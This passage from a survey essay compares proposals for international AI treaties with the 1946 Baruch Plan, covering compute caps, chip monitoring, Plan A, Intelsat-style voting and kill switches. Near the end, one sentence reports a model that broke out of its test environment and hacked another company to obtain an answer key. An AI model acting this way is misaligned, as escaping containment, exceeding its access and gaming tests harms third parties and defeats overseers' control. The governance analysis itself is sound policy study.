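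The assembly also could not compel them to join, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Similarly, in 1946 Stalin could have refused to let the Atomic Development Authority into the Soviet Union even without a vote in the Security Council. Guerreschi's process therefore removes the veto from the drafting of the treaty, but each state can still refuse to join. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* concedes that American and Chinese participation is crucial for safety, but predicts that the lab will give other states strong reasons to take part before those two countries do.

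The change could still help, because under unanimity a reluctant power can stall the talks for years without openly rejecting anything. A finished charter would force it to accept or refuse a definite offer, and a later government could reverse a refusal. Guerreschi points to the International Criminal Court, which NGOs and small states such as Trinidad and Tobago promoted until 124 states had joined. But neither the United States nor China has ratified the court's statute. The court can work without them because it can prosecute crimes committed on its members' territory, but similar jurisdiction would not let an AI authority inspect a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

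Guerreschi and Savio think the project would be worthwhile even if the superpowers never joined, because members would bargain with them from a stronger position on trade and safety. That depends on who joins. A group that included the makers of essential chip equipment would have real influence, but in 2024 the initiative reported meetings mainly with African states. The group would also build a lab aiming for world leadership in AGI, which would add a competitor to the race if the superpowers stayed out.

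Weighted voting is meant to make joining more attractive to the United States and China. If population and GDP counted equally and every country took part, each of the two would have roughly a sixth of the votes, and the rest of the world could outvote them both. Bostrom thought Stalin refused the Baruch Plan because he feared being outvoted. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative offers AI superpowers substantially more weight than other states. This would reduce the danger, but only a veto would guarantee that neither country ever lost an important vote.

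### The turn to President Trump

The organisers had difficulty with the first step. They planned a summit in Geneva for June 2024, but held a preliminary meeting instead and postponed the summit to November and then to spring 2025. By the end of 2025, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reported a "major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It now tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Donald Trump to lead an AI treaty with Xi Jinping.

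Guerreschi argues that a perfect treaty among 100 nations would achieve nothing unless the United States and China signed it. He thinks Xi would probably not join a treaty led by others, but he sees Trump as the obstacle because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance. He argues that Trump likes large deals and, with approval ratings of 35 to 40 per cent, could use a success. He also cites a finding that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international treaty. The coalition has written profiles of people it thinks could influence Trump, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Pope Leo XIV, and believes that most of them are privately uneasy about the race. Its pitch to Trump stresses that Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born.

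This strategy is more realistic about where power lies, but it gives up much of the original argument. In January 2025 Guerreschi had written that campaigners could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, even in the best case. The great powers were to give their approval at the end of the process, but the campaign now seeks it at the start. The coalition still promises a better treaty-making model than that of 1946, and other states could still join an assembly once Trump and Xi had agreed to hold one. But the two leaders would have little reason to convene an assembly that could overrule them. The central question of *The ASI Race*, the coalition's draft programme for a symposium in Rome, is whether anyone can design a process that would lead both countries to sign.

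During a tour of California and Washington in October 2025, the coalition counted more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It published an open letter to Trump in May 2026 and held its first round table in Washington that September, then replaced the round tables with private consultations about the contents of a treaty. By autumn it claimed "working channels" to four of twelve "power brokers". These figures measure access, not whether any adviser has recommended a treaty to Trump. The coalition was also seeking $30,000 to cover the next 90 days.

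### Would China follow?

The plan assumes that Xi would agree if Trump made a serious offer. Guerreschi was less sure in his 2024 keynote. He found China's language about equal rights in AI encouraging, but warned that each month without action made it look more like a bid for dominance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that Beijing will treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts. It adds that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and that China has never had such a crisis.

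Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the two sides to discuss slowing AI development but told readers not to expect a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, preferred that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating. All of this falls far short of a treaty on the scale of the Baruch Plan, though the talks give advocates of such a treaty something to build on.

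Like the coalition, Brundage and Werner (2025) appealed to Trump's ambitions, arguing in *America First Meets Safety First* that an AI deal with China could define his legacy as a peacemaker.

### Reactions from outside

Few people outside the coalition appear to have assessed its plan in print. Guerreschi lists prominent figures who he says have independently called for or endorsed the Baruch model, though he notes that they are not members. Yoshua Bengio described it in a 2024 podcast as "an important avenue to explore". The list also includes Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* used the plan only to illustrate a leading country's choices, and Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund is the coalition's main donor. People can support the analogy without supporting a constituent assembly or a campaign aimed at Trump's advisers.

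The most direct criticism comes from readers of Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty* on the forum LessWrong. One objected that the case for Trump relies on him acting unexpectedly. The reader agreed that low approval ratings show he needs a success, but argued that this doesn't mean he will start making better decisions, and that a president who has rejected treaties will probably keep rejecting them. The reader also thought that AI companies committed to rapid development could offer Trump more money than the coalition could. Guerreschi replied that influential people might still sway him by appealing to other motives, such as vanity, and that his unpopularity made him easier to persuade.

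Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but worried that the campaigners were "odd and not-well-connected" and so poorly suited to persuading powerful people. In reply, Guerreschi cited his wealthy upbringing, his contacts in Palm Beach and the Vatican, and the meetings from the 2025 tour. Neither exchange discussed the constituent assembly, which has drawn even less outside comment. Nobody replied when Guerreschi introduced it on the same forum in January 2025 and asked for criticism.

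## What do treaties to pool and cap AI chips take from atomic control?

Guerreschi's campaign concentrates on how governments should negotiate an AI treaty. Other groups have drafted what a treaty would forbid, and most of their proposals rely on controlling AI chips. Some would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and some would also gather the chips where inspectors can watch them. Like the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, these proposals assume that a state cannot build the dangerous technology without a scarce physical input, so whoever controls the input can prevent it. But they borrow mostly from the inspections and arms treaties of later decades, and they leave the chips with their owners.

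### From a compute cap to a full treaty

In 2023 Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on any AI training run, with an exception only for MAGIC, their planned international consortium. Their reasons were that a 1998 estimate suggested computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4 already beat most people in professional exams, and several experts expected AGI within a few years. These reasons support a low cap, but they do not show that danger begins at 10²⁴ operations. Miotti and Wasil expected MAGIC to revise the figure as algorithms improved.

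Miotti and Wasil modeled their demand that developers prove their systems safe on nuclear regulation. American rules limit how much a reactor may raise the risk of cancer among people living nearby, and they wanted a similar fixed limit on extinction risk.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website offers MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to readers, including members of Congress, who have asked what laws would help. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published the full version in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation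 of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI published a short, informal restatement, *Summary*, in May 2026.

PauseAI wants a broadly similar treaty. It asks for an international agency like the IAEA and a pause in training the most powerful general-purpose models.

### What the draft agreement would require

The United States and China would lead the MIRI agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first but could admit others. A technical body would handle daily decisions. The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

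- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Models from before the agreement remain legal, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

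Frontier models already exceeded the upper limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but new ones would have to stay under the limit. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

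Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a facility were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

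Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could buy chips from each other fairly freely, but selling the machines that make them would require the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could use the machines to build a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

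Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here. The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over unmonitored sites, and more efficient chips. Governments would permit some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, but estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

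The consultants of 1946 rejected a similar system of inspection, partly because it was so intrusive. Scher and colleagues accept the intrusion because they see no other way to stop AI progress.

### How long would it take to break the cap?

The length of a training run is its total operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Sixteen chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years.

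Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient violator. An H100 runs about twice as fast if it calculates with less precise numbers, and they assume that it uses 50 per cent of its capacity. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. The same assumptions give the following times for larger clusters, alongside the proposed schedule for registering them:

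| H100 chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the schedule closely matches the time they would need to complete an illegal run. It allows more time for the smallest clusters than the agreement's main text, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 chips.

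These are the times needed to break the cap, which is deliberately cautious. The breakout time for superintelligence is unknown because nobody knows how much compute it would require. If it took 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap, 16 chips would need 2,000 years and 100,000 chips about four months. On that assumption, a small hidden cluster would be far less dangerous than a government that expelled the inspectors from a large declared data centre. The consultants of 1946, by comparison, counted on at least a year's warning after the seizure of an atomic plant.

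Better algorithms shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. If a model takes 10²⁴ operations today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ after *n* years. After one year of progress, sixteen chips could train it in eight months, and after three years they could train it in 27 days. After a little more than four years, it would take less than 10²² operations, and nobody would need permission to train it. If progress were tenfold a year, as the 2026 plan based on MAGIC estimates, the operations needed would fall to 10²² in two years.

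Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven. Under their proposed agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, after which the change would need the Council's approval. But if the thresholds kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips.

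### Does the comparison with uranium hold?

The 1946 plans would have controlled uranium from the mine onwards. For chips, the equivalent of the mine is the factory, and there are fewer advanced chip factories than there were potential mines. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Probably only two or three plants can run the process that produces most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory AI chips need.

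Chips are also easier to control because they have a short useful life, while a hidden store of uranium would stay useful. An authority that supervised every chip factory would gradually come to supervise most useful chips, even if it had missed some at the start.

But countries can mine uranium only where deposits exist, while any country with enough skill and money can try to build a chip factory. China is already developing its own supply chain. Many chips have also escaped control. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

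The most serious difference from atomic control is that the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system keeps falling, by about two-thirds every year. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and better designs reduced the amount engineers needed in practice more slowly than that. Inspectors of AI chips would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters to maintain the same protection.

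Some proposed technical limits on chips resemble denaturing, which would have made reactor fuel unsuitable for bombs. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much more communication between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables, so owners could run existing models but not train new ones. Designers might also build locks into the chips.

Slow cables would be much easier to reverse than denaturing, which would have taken months or years to undo. A government that expelled the inspectors could replace the cables with ordinary networking equipment. New training methods that needed less communication would also make the cables ineffective. Locks inside the chips would be harder to remove, but Scher and colleagues expect the best versions to take two to five years to develop, so they want inspectors on site from the beginning.

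### Monitoring instead of ownership

Scher and colleagues propose a "consolidation" of chips that would let large data centres stay where they are, under private rather than international ownership, as long as they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

Like MAGIC, the agreement would depend on the kind of inspection that the 1946 consultants rejected, because inspectors would have to find out what private owners were doing with lawful chips.

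Inspection has improved since then. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. This equipment weakens the consultants' objection that inspection takes too many people. It does less to address their other worry, that rivals who ran their own plants would remain suspicious of each other.

Scher and colleagues explain which precedents they used for each article. They modelled the preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They took the wording on satellites and other remote monitoring from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act, the only one of these precedents from 1946, for their limits on research. The Act made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when private researchers discovered it.

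The act differs greatly from the international plans of the same year, under which the United States would gradually have shared its atomic knowledge. Scher and colleagues do not present those plans as a source for their agreement. Both schemes control a scarce input, but that does not show that one came from the other. The agreement might eventually move closer to the 1946 plans, since one suggested condition for lifting its restrictions is a globally monitored project to develop AI.

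### Enforcement and the veto

Baruch wanted to prevent any state from vetoing its own punishment. Scher and colleagues keep the veto but make it less important. Their Executive Council needs a consensus to order a surprise inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. But a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act without the Council's approval. It would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The Council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate, and other members would promise not to retaliate if it was justified.

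Acheson and Wallace assumed in 1946 that other states could act against a violator despite a veto, and the MIRI agreement would put this in writing. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

The precedents for such attacks are less reassuring, because the countries attacked had no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, American safety would depend on China, which has nuclear weapons, keeping its promise not to retaliate.

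A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

They do not think governments are ready to sign. They sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration and moves to confidential exchanges about data centres and powerful AI systems. The full agreement would come only after the two countries had tested inspection methods.

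### How Plan A differs

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a slower path to superintelligence instead of a halt. Its *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a story about a successful slowdown, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Between those dates, both governments limit AI capabilities and raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

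The chip controls are similar to MIRI's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would jointly supervise chip factories, trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to find at least 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

Plan A takes the opposite approach to research. Companies would publish their training methods and the activity of their research data centres but keep conversations with customers private. Dozens of companies in several countries could then catch up with the leaders. In an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says a monopoly on AI would be terrible. He wants each country to regulate its own companies while everyone else checks the results.

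Plan A rejects the central idea of the Atomic Development Authority, that a single body should carry out all of the most dangerous research. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, which is a better comparison than international ownership. Openness is also a method of inspection. Kokotajlo expects rivals and independent experts who read public logs to notice dangerous work sooner than official auditors who visit monthly.

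Some chips would remain hidden, but the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. To critics who expect such a project to move much faster, Kokotajlo replies that if a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest data centres could do so in months, which would make the present race even more dangerous. This is a good argument for preferring a deal to an unregulated race, but it does not show that the deal would hold.

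### Mutual destruction and the siting plan of 1946

Under Plan A, countries would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed they could race much faster than before. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States and China might each use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the other country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's centres without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo is willing to consider other host countries.

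The 1946 proposal to balance the siting of atomic plants among countries also prepared for a collapse, but it would have left each major power with plants that could make bomb material. If a state broke Plan A, both sides would lose their new data centres, so neither could use them in a race.

The two plans would also leave different balances of power if they collapsed. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, explains that countries would keep a reserve of chips equal to what they had before the deal. The United States would hold 80 per cent of these reserves and China 8 per cent. In the 2040 scenario, the United States has less than twice as much compute as China, but after mutual destruction it would have ten times as much. The consultants of 1946 wanted the major powers to be in balance if their plan collapsed, whereas Plan A would restore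 most of America's original lead in chips. China would keep what it had learned from published research, but its negotiators might still consider the terms unfair.

### Would governments carry out the threat?

Forethought compares the new chips to dry tinder. In Plan A, software progress pauses around 2030, but the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks by 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day by 2040 (about 600 times faster).

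The threat of destruction has to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. As in nuclear deterrence, a government might not destroy a cheating rival's data centres for fear of losing its own in retaliation. To keep the rival from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The rival might also have copied its AI system elsewhere before the attack.

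A third power would complicate matters further. If some European data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would need China's help to stop a European project.

Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive enough that governments use it only as a last resort, but not so violent that it starts a world war. Forethought worries that the expense would stop them from using it at all, and suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies before anyone could check it.

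Forethought would prefer to stop expanding compute while improving software slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but would find it hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and large models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall and unsure which approach is safer.

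The MIRI agreement would reduce the problem by restricting software research and allowing the Council to limit annual chip production. But it might have to last for decades, and Astral Codex Ten gives historical reasons to doubt that it could. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten, than rely on a short one.

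Critics also disagree about whether Plan A is complete. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a reader who welcomes open research, calls it half a deal because it has no real procedures for making decisions. The governments could see each other's work and destroy each other's chips, but they would still need a way to settle disputes about what to allow. Scher and colleagues do specify a way to decide, but it requires consensus, so either leading power can block a decision.

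Another weakness of their agreement is that it mainly controls training. They wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem to contribute much to building superintelligence, but warned that governments would need stricter controls on use once AI could automate much of AI research. By July 2026, Kokotajlo was discussing an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A treaty signed today would probably need stricter controls on use than the 2025 draft contains.

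Stricter controls would increase fears of government misuse. Scher and colleagues admit that centralising chips and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest multilateral oversight and narrow legal powers as safeguards. However, the two countries with the most authority under their agreement would also have the most power to weaken them.

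The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He has also changed his mind about the first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it reaches a deal with China, perhaps by requiring them to spend 80 per cent of their compute on serving customers and only 20 per cent on research and training. He expects this to slow both countries because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

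## Why do some authors prefer Intelsat as a model?

The MIRI treaty and Plan A both need the United States and China to agree. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 without the Soviet Union. The United States held most of the votes, its allies paid part of the cost, and other countries joined later. Forethought proposes it as a model for developing AGI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so a commercial venture deserves attention alongside the Manhattan Project and CERN.

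### How the United States came to share its satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, but the United States launched the first communications satellite a year later. The Soviet Union followed in 1965 and western Europe in 1974. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for early talks with European countries, said that only the United States had launched communications satellites, though the Soviet Union could presumably do so soon.

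Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could get a victory in the space race. In May he announced plans for a moon landing and a global satellite system. American officials also hoped to win over developing countries before they turned to communism, according to Forethought. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

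A 1962 act therefore provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, founded in February 1963 according to its own history of its first fifteen years (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone companies and other carriers held half the shares and the public held the other half, while the President appointed three of the fifteen directors.

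Within a month of the act, the American government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poorer countries would demand one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance them. The governments signed in August 1964, two years after the act.

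### Votes and money in the 1964 agreement

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists nineteen prospective members and an estimated cost of $200 million. Each member had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, representing the United States, had 61 per cent (Forethought gives 60.1), so it owed $122 million. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because its calls to Hawaii counted.

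Members tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide these alone once members with another 8.5 points were present to form a quorum. On fourteen important matters, the supporters needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. But if sixty days passed without agreement on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them.

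New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, which would have reduced the American share to 50.6 per cent. The United States could therefore block any proposal on an important matter. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

Comsat managed the system, but the members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. When bids were equally good, Comsat was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in line with their quotas. Members could use inventions from these contracts for the satellite system without paying royalties. The UK Foreign Office text excludes information about rockets from this sharing. Rockets that carried satellites could also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States shared the commercial technology but kept the more dangerous rocket technology to itself.

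Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### The American share declines

The 1964 agreement was temporary. It required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which members hoped to have in force by January 1970. The permanent arrangements did not take effect until February 1973, so the United States kept its favourable terms for three extra years. American negotiators had expected to accept weaker terms later in exchange for early control, and had tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

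Under the permanent voting rules, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces as *Article IX*, a member could no longer cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. An important decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, regardless of their votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block the first route on its own, but it needed three other governors to block the second. Comsat also lost management of the system, after a transition that ended in 1979.

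The Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria sent observers to the 1969 conference, according to a COMSAT newsletter from the time. The Soviet Union then set up its own organisation in 1971, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Forethought points out that most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, so the country had little need of an international system.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. National and regional satellites then took some of its business, President Reagan allowed American competitors in 1984, and fibre-optic cables crossed the Atlantic from 1988. New companies complained that Intelsat's intergovernmental status and its ownership by national telephone companies kept them out of markets, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's *Telecommunications* records that many members,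 by contrast, thought their duty to serve every country without price discrimination made it hard to compete. Intelsat's assets passed to a private successor in July 2001.

### MacAskill's plan for AGI

Forethought's 2025 report left open the membership and voting shares of an "Intelsat for AGI". The philosopher William MacAskill proposes both in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine democracies would found the project. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He includes the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for their part in making chips.

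The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could also buy shares but could not vote.

Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and allows larger runs with the project's permission and oversight. One or more existing companies would do the development under contract. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project has a large enough lead to be able to pause.

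The United States would keep half the data centres and control of ordinary decisions. It would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies would gain profits, access to chips and some influence over a technology that might otherwise leave them powerless. Non-members that stayed below the training limit and did not attack members would get a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

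China could not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse, but it could join later. He leaves out Taiwan, the most important chip producer, to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

### Who could block a decision?

Major decisions include releasing a model and setting the goals that developers train it to follow. In MacAskill's main text they need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Suppose that the project must decide whether to release a new model, that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, and that countries own and vote all the remaining shares:

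| Countries in favour | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes |
| United States, four other founders and every later member and non-member | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails |

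The United States alone can block the release, and so can any four of the other founders, even though they have only 7.5 per cent of the votes. If three of the other founders object, the United States and the remaining five need another 5.3 percentage points from countries outside the founding group. China could not block the release alone even if it joined and bought all 23 per cent on sale.

The allies' power depends heavily on the founder rule, which the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits. The draft also does not specify whether unsold shares, or shares owned by companies, count towards the total. If they do not, the United States starts with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and can take every major decision alone until other countries have bought more than one of the 23 points on sale. Intelsat's negotiators avoided this problem by setting the required majority relative to the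 largest member's vote, so that member always needed partners.

### Protecting the trained model

Voting rules would be worth little if the American government could seize the data centres once they held an AGI. MacAskill therefore wants every founder's leaders to have access to kill switches for the data centres. He would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The encrypted weights would be divided among the founders so that any six could unlock them together.

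Shamir's secret sharing can do this. Engineers hide the decryption key in a polynomial of degree five and give each founder one point on the curve. Six points reveal the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. This protects the model only while it is stored. To use it, the project would have to decrypt it on chips, half of them on American soil, and a government that controlled the building might copy it there. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it proves technically feasible.

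He also doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder alternative. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own, so the allies could slow an American takeover of the project but not prevent it.

### Does this solve the problem of 1946?

Intelsat required much less of the United States than the Baruch Plan had, and nothing of the Soviet Union. The United States gave up 39 per cent of a satellite system and received up to $78 million towards its cost. It also gained the cooperation of countries that would have to allow ground stations on their soil and agree to reserve radio frequencies. The 1964 agreement needed only two governments' signatures and took effect on the day it opened for signature.

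An AGI project modeled on Intelsat could also start without its main rival, since neither China nor the UN Security Council could veto its creation. But the 1946 plans could not have worked without the Soviet Union. Intelsat could, because the Soviet satellite network, Intersputnik, did not endanger anyone. If AGI is as dangerous as MacAskill fears, a rival Chinese project would matter far more than Intersputnik did, and the members of the joint project would still have to either persuade China to stop or stay far enough ahead of it.

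MacAskill accepts part of this. He says that, compared with a global project under the UN, his plan carries a greater risk of racing or conflict with China but less risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025, proposes a club that gives the allies less power. The United States would develop frontier AI with allied democracies and Western companies. Unlike MacAskill, Belfield includes Taiwan. He mentions Intelsat only as one of several precedents and prefers the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid different amounts for different levels of access. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

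Belfield expects the allies to have no formal votes. The American government would consult them before deciding. Its security agencies would guard data centres on American soil. The allies' power would come from their ability to leave. The chip-making allies could join Britain, Canada and France in threatening to build a rival project. Belfield considers this threat only partly credible, because the Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

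The partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model and increase their investment only if the pilot went well. Later the partnership might get priority access to advanced chips, or even the whole supply, which would bring most frontier training into the partnership without a formal ban on private projects. Governments would have to commit to less at the start than under a treaty that fixes every share on the first day.

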